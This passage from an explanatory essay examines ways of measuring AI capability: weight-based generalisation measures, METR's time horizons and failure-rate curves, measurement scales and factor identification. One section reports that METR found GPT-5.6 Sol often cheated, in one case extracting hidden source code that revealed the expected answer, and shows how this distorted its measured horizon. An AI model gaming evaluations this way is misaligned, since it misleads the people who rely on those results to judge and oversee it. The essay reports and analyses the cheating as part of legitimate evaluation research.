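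Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite work showing that in one simple form of training, sharpness settles at a level inversely proportional to the learning rate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* counts sharpness among the quantities that follow simple laws. Sharpness may therefore belong in a theory of how networks train even if it is a poor predictor of how well they perform.

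A measure can also be unreliable even if rescaling doesn't affect it. One example is the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a network to recognise clothes, then trained it again with a different algorithm for adjusting the weights. The path norm fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the error on new pictures barely changed.

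Zhang and Louis had more success with the probability that randomly chosen weights would fit the training data. A bound based on this probability correctly ranked three sets of images by difficulty and tracked the fall in errors as the amount of data grew. But the calculation doesn't use the trained weights, so two networks with the same design and training data have the same bound even if they were trained by different methods. The bound therefore can't be the Q_m of a finished model.

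### A limit in principle

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that there are limits to how well any formula can predict a network's accuracy on unseen inputs. Suppose a network has to sort inputs into two classes and has seen the labels of half of all possible inputs. The remaining labels could be one set or the exact opposite. The trained network is the same in both cases, so any measure based on the network and its training data also has the same value. But if the network gets 90% of the unseen inputs right in one case, it gets only 10% right in the other.

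Their theorem compares the size of the training set with the largest number of examples that a type of network could fit however they were labeled. If the training set is at most half that number, no estimate based only on the training data and the learned function can be relied on to come within about 12.5 percentage points of the true error rate. Any such estimate fails for at least 49% of the possible combinations of training method and data. Taking the training method into account helps only partly, because a method that learns well on enough kinds of data can't also have an error rate that is always predictable.

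Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers most measures based on sharpness or the size of the weights, though they acknowledge that others disagree. The theorem doesn't rule out a measure that works on real photographs or text, which are far from arbitrary. But any such measure must rely on an assumption about the data, just as predicting one benchmark from another requires an assumption about what the tasks have in common.

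### The spectrum of the weights

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tried to judge networks without any data. The weights between two layers form a matrix W, which stretches its input more in some directions than in others. The squares of these stretching factors are the eigenvalues of the matrix WᵀW, and a histogram of them is the layer's spectrum. In a typical matrix of random numbers, the spectrum stops at a fairly definite upper edge. Training tends to add a long tail of larger values, which Martin, Peng and Mahoney describe with a power law:

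**ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)**

Here ρ(λ) is how common eigenvalues of size λ are. If α is 2, eigenvalues ten times as large are 100 times rarer, and if α is 4, they are 10,000 times rarer. In this theory, a low α is a sign that the layer has learned more structure from the training data.

In four families of published image classifiers, the average of α over a network's layers, with more weight given to layers with larger eigenvalues, predicted the published error rates with an R² between 0.89 and 0.98 within each family. Computing this average does not require running the networks on any images.

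This is impressive for a measure that uses no data, but three of the four families had only four to six members. The size of the largest eigenvalue, without α, did slightly better in two families. The networks in a family also differ mostly in depth, and deeper ones usually do better, so counting the layers might have worked about as well. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) describes the early success as being on image tasks and in comparisons within a group of models.

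A network's weights can contain information about its performance. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports an R² above 0.98 for programs that predicted the accuracy of small image classifiers from simple statistics of their weights. The collection contained 120,000 such networks. But these programs learned from many similar networks, so they could be accurate without identifying a quantity that matters in other kinds of networks.

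*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) applies the rescaling objection to the weighted average. If we multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten, the network's outputs don't change, but the first layer's eigenvalues become 100 times larger. We can therefore make that layer's contribution as large as we like. The objection doesn't apply to α on its own, because α depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

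To test α, researchers used the fact that some layers of a trained network can be reset to their random starting values with almost no effect on accuracy. They trained 100 small networks to read handwritten digits. Accuracy averaged 97%, and the average α for each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, inside the range of 2 to 6 that counts as good under the theory. When they reset single layers to their starting values, many networks stayed accurate even though the layer's α was far outside that range. When they filled layers with new random values, some networks lost much of their accuracy even though α stayed around 5.

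The first result could reasonably be explained by saying that α correctly indicated that the reset layers were untrained, and that the networks didn't need them. This doesn't explain the second result. Mason-Williams and colleagues also fixed α at chosen values throughout training, and report that networks can do well on new data whatever their average α. So α seems to fail the fourth test, because setting it to a bad value need not make a network worse.

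Researchers also disagree about which values are good. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives the good range as 2 to 4 and associates higher values with under-trained, nearly random layers. By that standard, five of the six layers in the digit readers would typically be under-trained.

### The local learning coefficient

Another candidate, the local learning coefficient, comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. The theory describes the region of all weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient here, not an eigenvalue.

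If there is one weight w and the loss is w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so its length is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If there are two weights and the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. In these cases, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. λ can also fall between multiples of 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is much flatter than w² near its minimum, λ = 1/4.

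In the network with output w₁w₂x, the loss is zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 and rises only when the weights move off it. λ is therefore 1/2, so the two weights in effect act as one. Rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) changes the sharpness but not λ.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead let the weights wander randomly around their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and record the average loss along the way:

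**estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)**

Here n is the number of training examples and β sets the strength of the pull. The calculation resembles one in the physics of gases. Each independent way a molecule can move holds the same average energy, so physicists can work out the number of ways from the heat needed to warm the gas. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* therefore calls the estimate a heat capacity.

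The post mentions an experiment on networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face (9 + 5 = 2). Some networks memorised the sums in their training data and others learned a general method. The estimate tracked how long a description of the learned algorithm would have to be. We would want this result, because a network with a short general method should do better on new sums than one with a long list of answers.

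But the post also argues that the theory behind λ doesn't fit realistic networks. The theory's predictions become exact only as the amount of data grows without limit while the number of weights stays fixed, and a large network might need an impossibly large amount of data for them to be approximately right. According to the post, estimates of λ also don't change with the amount of data in the way the theory predicts. Its author still values the measurements and would like researchers to interpret them without this theory. The measurements could remain useful without it, as temperature did after physicists gave up the caloric theory of heat.

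Evidence linking local learning coefficients to benchmark scores is missing. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether these coefficients can predict what a model will be able to do.

### Language models

No published study appears to predict the benchmark scores of frontier language models from quantities measured inside the network. Outside researchers would struggle to conduct one because the developers of most of these models keep the weights private.

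The results on image classifiers may not carry over to large language models. Jiang and colleagues' networks made almost no mistakes on their training data, so differences in their errors on new data were differences in the generalisation gap. Large language models are still far from their lowest possible loss, as Du and colleagues noted. Pretraining loss already measures quite well how much these models have learned, which may matter more than how well they generalise from it.

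Studies of spectra in smaller language models are also discouraging. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) replaced a standard component in models of several sizes, which lowered α at every size. In the smallest model, with 64 million parameters and 118 million tokens of training text, the average α fell from 4.18 to 2.76. Under the theory, this drop would be an improvement, but the replacement hampered training when there was plenty of data.

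*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's pattern of α values can be used to trace it to its base model, even after very different kinds of further training. But if further training changes α so little, then α, like pretraining loss, probably can't explain why two systems built on the same base model get different scores.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* is more optimistic. It cites simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, and regularities that appear in many different systems, as signs that a theory is emerging. Its goal is a theory that derives performance from first principles, but it still lists predicting scaling laws among the open problems. The UK AISI agenda raises the question of which few variables would describe a network during training, suggests spectra as one possibility, and reports no known earlier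 work on the question.

### Mechanisms as evidence of a cause

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for parts of a network that do particular jobs, rather than for one number that describes the whole network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes their work as similar to biology and its own approach as similar to physics.

Measurements inside the network could provide evidence that correlations between scores can't. If models that are good at syllogisms are also good at planning, the reason could be one shared ability or overlapping sets of small skills. If researchers disabled one component and both scores fell while recall of facts stayed the same, that would support one shared ability. If each score depended on different components, "reasoning" would look more like a name for a collection of skills. Borsboom's causal account of validity requires evidence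 of this kind.

Deleting part of a network is evidence that tasks share an ability only if the harm is selective. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted the largest tenth of the stretching factors in transformers, which severely harmed both text prediction and reasoning. The networks clearly needed these factors, but that doesn't show that the two tasks share an ability, since cutting the power to a computer also stops every program on it, whether or not the programs have anything in common.

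So far, as Freiesleben noted, researchers have mostly found mechanisms for things as narrow as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. A mechanism for addition might explain part of a score on arithmetic word problems, but almost none of a score on a law exam. The narrowness of these findings is only weak evidence that broader mechanisms don't exist, because researchers need examples where they know what a component should do in order to identify it, and such examples are much easier to write for addition than for reasoning.

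General abilities may come from thousands of narrow mechanisms, much as the temperature of a gas comes from the motion of many molecules. Physicists can calculate the temperature from the average energy of the molecules, but nobody has a similar rule for combining narrow mechanisms into a benchmark score.

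## Time horizons and the problem of units

Most of the quantities proposed for AI have no unit that means anything to an outsider. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 because it chose that number, and nobody can say what one point is worth. METR's time horizons are in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced them with this formula:

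**P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))**

- t is the time a skilled human needs for the task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.
- α is a slope, which determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function.

This is the Epoch index's equation with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But Epoch AI has to estimate difficulty from models' scores on the benchmark, while METR measures it by timing people on the tasks. So the formula could predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, provided that someone has timed people on it and the tasks are of the same general kind.

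Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours, and α is 0.7 with logarithms to base 2. A half-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(1.4), or about 80%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the chance is σ(−1.4), or about 20%. On a new benchmark with 70 half-hour tasks and 30 eight-hour tasks, the model should score about 62%.

### How METR times a task

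METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a two-hour task. Each task typically has about four attempts, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and for 29% of the tasks METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead.

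A task's measured time depends on who does it. On some issues from METR's own code, its contractors took much longer than the code's maintainers, and the AI models' results fit the contractors' times better. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The measured time also leaves out failed attempts, so when most engineers fail a task, its time comes only from the few who finish it.

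Human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unsupervised. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

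### The latest values

GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's is about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

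The values below 16 hours aren't very precise either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the fitting method that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In a separate METR note on the measure's limitations (2026), one of the original paper's main authors says that many people overstate how precise the measure is.

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different values. The model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In its evaluation, METR (2026) reports how the horizon depends on the treatment of such attempts:

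| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of the three horizon values as robust. Counting cheating as failure lowers the horizon of a model that could have solved the task without cheating, so the result partly measures the model's tendency to cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

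### A half-life for AI agents

METR's formula needs two numbers for each model, h and α. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that one might be enough. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

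P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, that the agent has to succeed at all of them, and that it rarely recovers from a mistake.

Unlike METR's formula, the proposal predicts a fixed ratio between an agent's horizons at different success rates. For an 80% chance of success, t/h must equal ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322, so every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes and METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

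Claude Opus 4.5 fit much less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Both of METR's horizons are noisy estimates from a fitted curve, but the prediction is more than three times the estimate.

Ord had claimed only that a constant failure rate roughly described AI performance on METR's tasks, and had asked for a proper statistical comparison. He also noticed that people didn't fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

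### Whether the failure rate changes

Hamilton (2026) made the comparison Ord had asked for, using the Weibull curve from the statistics of survival times:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that this result counted against his hypothesis. He put k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

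With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be 15% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is closer to 27 minutes but still too high. With the human value of k, it would be about 14 minutes. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human k, and was puzzled when its estimated k was similar to other agents'.

METR's logistic formula fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right. Even the 80% horizon is uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's published 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

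Such differences could also explain why the failure rate seems to fall, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on hard tasks and 8 hours on easy ones, and a suite contains equal numbers of each:

| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% |

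The agent's failure rate is constant within each task but lower on easy tasks, so nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. It succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks, which would imply about 6% at eight hours if every task had the same constant failure rate. The actual figure is 25%, so someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the agent fails less often the longer it works on a task.

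Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like Hamilton's can't distinguish these explanations, and proposes running the agent on each task twice. In the table, the chance that both runs of a one-hour task succeed is 25% for hard tasks and 84% for easy ones, which averages 55%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two must match if the failure rate is constant during a task, because two one-hour runs offer as many chances to fail as one two-hour run. If the rate fell during a task, one two-hour run would succeed more often than both one-hour runs.

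In METR's data, Zhao found no model with a clearly falling rate. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the rate seemed to rise. On the newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao included only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent, which Zhao can't verify.

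A rising failure rate could mean that errors build up, or that long tasks are harder for AI than we would expect from how long they take humans. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of reliability at each step, reports that failure accelerates, but we would need similar results on METR's tasks before applying this finding to time horizons.

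Ord's idea is therefore not an exact law, though it may still describe individual tasks better than the averages suggest. For now, we need at least two numbers to predict a model's success rate at every task length, and predictions far from the 50% horizon depend heavily on which curve we choose.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

Some critics doubt that time is a sensible measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard in different ways. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand takes a great deal of labour, which is not the main difficulty in persuading a president to end a war. Saying that Isaac Newton had a long time horizon also doesn't seem to explain much about his productivity.

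One reply is that AI models may be limited by different things than people are. Working memory explains some of the differences between people's abilities, but it might explain little among beings with vastly more of it. Similarly, time horizons could explain differences between models without explaining what was special about Newton. The critics can accept this, since they proposed the comparison with people as a sanity check, not a requirement.

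METR requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a system in which every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

A second objection is that METR's tasks have precise instructions and answers that a computer can check. Developers can easily train models on such tasks, so models may do unusually well on them. But nobody can write a marking scheme in advance for inventing a new scientific theory. The critics say that using METR's tasks to predict when AI will transform the world is like using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the Moon landing.

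METR's researchers had examined part of this problem by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task involved a novel situation or real-time coordination. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. The critics consider this very weak evidence because the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8. METR itself estimates that writing a good research paper has between 9 and 15.

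Other defenders compare the trend to scaling laws, which people trust because they have held up, not because anyone derived them from first principles. This is a good reply to those who reject the trend because it lacks a theory. But critics answer that scaling laws have much more evidence behind them, and that it is unclear what even scaling laws imply about when AI will acquire a particular ability.

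The evidence from other subjects is mixed. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. According to Nguyen and Fithian, human time predicted AI success poorly on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Human time therefore seems to measure difficulty well for software tasks, but its value elsewhere is doubtful. Predicting scores on many benchmarks would require a separate horizon for each kind of work, and for some kinds horizons might not help at all.

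### What the numbers on a scale mean

Even among software tasks, it isn't obvious that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Whether that question makes sense depends on the type of scale:

- An **ordinal scale** gives only the order. A thermoscope shows that one bath is hotter than another. We could replace its numbers with any others in the same order without losing information.
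- An **interval scale** also has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10° to 20° is the same size as the step from 20° to 30°. We can change the zero and the unit, as Fahrenheit does, but nothing else.
- A **ratio scale** has a true zero as well. Water at 20°C isn't twice as hot as water at 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point. On Kelvin's absolute scale the two are 293 and 283, so the warmer water is about 3.5% hotter.

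Hours are a ratio scale for human working time, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. It doesn't follow that the model is twice as capable. On the current suite, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if capability were proportional to time horizon, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI before it.

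METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling is equally hard for AI. They replaced log t in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to results for 26 models. On all twelve of their measures, their estimates predicted success on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's formula.

They found that difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a little improvement to do most 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement, although both are tenfold increases.

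Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI an ability score that does not involve hours. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's original estimates on its logarithmic plot. They match those estimates more closely than the pair's improved time horizons do. METR's numbers may therefore be a better measure of general ability on its tasks than of the length of task a model can do.

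### How the choice of curve sets the steps

Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates and the Epoch index both use the logistic curve to turn the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. Statisticians call such a curve a link function. The choice of link function is mostly a convention, but it determines the size of the steps on the ability scale.

Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark. To find the gap in ability between any two, we invert the link function. The logistic curve gives ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p. A common alternative, the complementary log-log curve, gives ln(−ln(1 − p)). Its mirror image, the log-log curve, gives −ln(−ln p) and has the same shape as the curves of Ord and Hamilton when task length is on a logarithmic scale.

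| Link function | 27% to 50% | 50% to 88% | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

All three curves put the models in the same order, but whether progress seems to have sped up between the second model and the third could depend on the curve.

More data helps only if we assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Results from many benchmarks can then show which shape fits best. If each curve can have its own shape, the scores establish only the order of the models.

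Some findings don't depend on the link function. If models do about equally well on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, those tasks are about equally hard under any link function. But the estimate of how much harder 5-hour tasks are does depend on which link function is used.

### Michell's challenge and Rasch's answer

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether traits such as intelligence are quantities. Joel Michell objects that his colleagues assume they are when they should be testing it. We can test whether length is a quantity by laying rods end to end and checking that their lengths add up, but we can't combine two people's abilities this way. A statistical model will still produce a scale with units that look equal, because whoever chose the model built those units into it.

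The Rasch model, in which every question has the same slope, offers the strongest answer to the problem of units. Suppose model A's ability is one unit above model B's. On an easy question, B might have a 73% chance of success and A an 88% chance. On a hard question, B might have a 12% chance and A a 27% chance. In both cases, A's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about 2.7 times B's. One unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question, so equal steps in ability have a definite meaning that doesn't depend on which questions we ask.

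Data can also contradict the Rasch model. The model implies that if one AI system is more likely than another to answer one question correctly, it is more likely to answer every question correctly. Any pair of systems that each do reliably better than the other on some questions is evidence against the model. This at least partly meets Michell's demand for a test.

A Rasch scale requires equal slopes, which benchmarks rarely have. By Epoch AI's figures, ten more points of capability multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML but by about 8 on ARC-AGI. To get a Rasch scale, researchers would have to discard benchmarks until the rest had the same slope, and they don't have many to spare. Epoch AI keeps the benchmarks and lets the slopes differ, so the effect of a point on the odds of success depends on the benchmark.

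Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of answering questions correctly. Chess has a similar scale, in which players' ratings determine their odds of winning. The best chess programs never lose to people, so they would rate as almost infinitely better than people on this scale. But much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake, which is only one part of playing well.

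The size of the units also depends on how inconsistently models perform. If models always answered questions below their ability correctly and always failed the others, the results would give only a ranking, not the distances between ranks. In METR's data, repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same result 83% of the time, while the logistic formula implies about 60%. Much of what the formula treats as chance comes from differences between tasks of the same length.

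### The case against any y-axis

*ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, the forum post that warned against counting similar benchmarks separately, is less critical of time horizons because they estimate a real-world quantity, whereas most benchmark scores have no natural unit. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes no exception for time horizons and argues that no existing measure divides AI capability into equal steps, so claims about how fast AI is improving in general have no firm meaning.

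The essay compares capability to skill at football. Sprint times are on a ratio scale, and faster players tend to be better, but a great footballer doesn't run ten times faster than an ordinary professional. Similarly, a measure can have excellent units and still track what we care about unevenly.

The essay argues that the exponential growth in time horizons and the roughly linear growth in the Epoch index show the same thing on different axes, although they can seem to disagree about AI progress. The logarithm of a model's time horizon is close to proportional to the percentage of METR's tasks it completes, and each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to an increase of about 6 percentage points. The reason could be that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get steadily harder for them. A model that improves steadily would then have an exponentially growing time horizon.

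Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, around the time that developers began training models to reason at length. The essay suggests that both could share a fault, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were best at. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, so the same improvement in a model produces a larger rise in score.

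METR's suite has a similar join. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly single short actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a collection called HCAST. If a long task is a chain of short actions, a small improvement in each action produces a large improvement on the whole task. A model that got steadily better at single actions would therefore seem to improve faster when it reached the longer tasks.

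METR's formula gives each model one slope for both parts, so succeeding at more short tasks can shorten a model's time horizon. If the data are changed so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it had failed, its 50% horizon gets about 25% shorter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

The explanation is plausible, but the essay describes the evidence as far from conclusive. Reasoning models may have improved faster, in which case the steeper benchmarks would be a coincidence or a consequence. Epoch AI checked its result against other measures and found the same acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's horizons, but not in WeirdML. The essay treats the WeirdML result as support for its explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a low slope. A better test would give old and new models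 the same fixed set of tasks, with enough easy and hard ones to measure every model well.

According to the essay, Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to its index, but holds that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, and that a change in the trend is a real change in the speed of progress. The claim of linearity is hard to defend without an independent way to tell whether two steps are equal. The claim about trend changes is easier to defend, because an abrupt enough change would show up on most reasonable scales. The choice of link function probably matters less than the table above suggests, since the index correlates 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

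### Which predictions need equal steps

The thesis that a few quantities determine benchmark scores doesn't by itself require those quantities to be measured in equal steps. If we replaced every model's capability with its cube, we could adjust each benchmark's curve to match and get exactly the same predictions.

If a single quantity determines benchmark scores, ranking models by that quantity is enough to predict which of two models will score higher on a new benchmark. The ranking also puts limits on a model's score. If a weaker model got 59% and a stronger one got 76%, a model ranked between them should score somewhere in that range, whatever units the quantity is measured in.

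We need a scale and a curve that fit together to predict where a model's score will fall between those of its neighbours, but the error can't be large when the neighbours are close. For models stronger than any tested so far, the error has no such limit. A trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, so two researchers who agree about every past score can make quite different forecasts for next year's models.

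Claims about the size of improvements also require a scale with equal steps. Examples are that progress is accelerating, that one release was a bigger advance than another, or that each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of capability. Saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale, which nobody has for capability.

METR can avoid some of these problems by making predictions in hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to predict that AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years. This prediction is about human working time, so it can be right or wrong even if capability has no units. But it depends on the trend continuing on tasks much longer than any in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty for AI should keep rising with human time as it has so far. Difficulty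 could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise much more steeply.

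## Why the same scores fit different constructs

Even if researchers agreed on the units of a scale, they could not tell from the scores alone which abilities produced them. Two researchers can explain the same table of results equally well with different constructs, and could still disagree no matter how many more models they tested. Statisticians call this a problem of identification. A quantity is identified if enough data of a given kind would determine its value.

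### One table, two descriptions

Suppose AI models differ in two unrelated abilities, reasoning and knowledge. A mathematics benchmark depends mostly on reasoning and a history benchmark mostly on knowledge. If 0 stands for an average model, the scores might be:

maths = 0.8 × reasoning + 0.2 × knowledge + error

history = 0.2 × reasoning + 0.8 × knowledge + error

If each ability has a variance of 1, the two together add 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 to the variance of each benchmark. The covariance of the benchmarks, which measures how much their scores rise and fall together, is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

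A second researcher prefers to describe the models by one general ability and a "lean", which is high for models that are better at knowledge than at reasoning:

maths = 0.71 × general − 0.42 × lean + error

history = 0.71 × general + 0.42 × lean + error

The variance is still 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 and the covariance is still 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. Each model's expected scores are also the same under both descriptions. For example, under the first description, a model with reasoning of 2 and knowledge of 1 has expected scores of 1.8 in maths and 1.2 in history. Under the second, the same model has a general ability of 2.12 and a lean of −0.71, which give the same expected scores.

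We can plot each model as a point, with reasoning on one axis and knowledge on the other. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, they represent general ability and how far a model leans toward reasoning or knowledge, but the points stay where they are. Axes at any other angle would fit the scores equally well. Adding more models or benchmarks doesn't help us choose an angle, because we can turn the axes for those too.

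However, only one angle may fit if the abilities are unrelated and don't follow a bell curve. For example, if most models were unusually strong or weak in one ability but rarely in both, the points would form a cross and we could see where the axes belong. But larger AI models tend to be better at most things, so their abilities are probably related.

Both descriptions also predict the same score on any new benchmark that depends on the same two abilities, but they suggest different effects of training. The two scores should rise in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 if training can raise reasoning alone, and equally if it can raise only general ability. Scores of finished models aren't enough to determine which is true, but a developer could train copies of one model in many different ways and see which pattern recurs.

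Without such experiments, researchers choose the axes by convention. Principal component analysis puts the first axis in the direction where the scores vary most. When all the benchmarks correlate positively, the first component is therefore general, and every later component must favour some benchmarks over others. The second component, which Burnham named "Claudiness", would have had this form whatever the models were like. Factor analysts more often rotate the axes until each benchmark depends mainly on one factor, which tends to produce several separate abilities. So one study may report a general ability and another several specific ones partly because they used different conventions.

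Researchers can also fix the axes with anchors, which are benchmarks they assume depend on only one ability. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses four: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard for logic and language. The other eight benchmarks could depend on all four abilities. The results look sensible, with GSM8K, another mathematics benchmark, depending strongly on the ability anchored by MATH. But researchers can't use the data to test the choice of anchors, because four others would have fit equally well.

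### Correlation without a general cause

Rotating the factor axes gives different descriptions of the same latent variables. There may also be no general variable, even if all the benchmarks correlate with each other.

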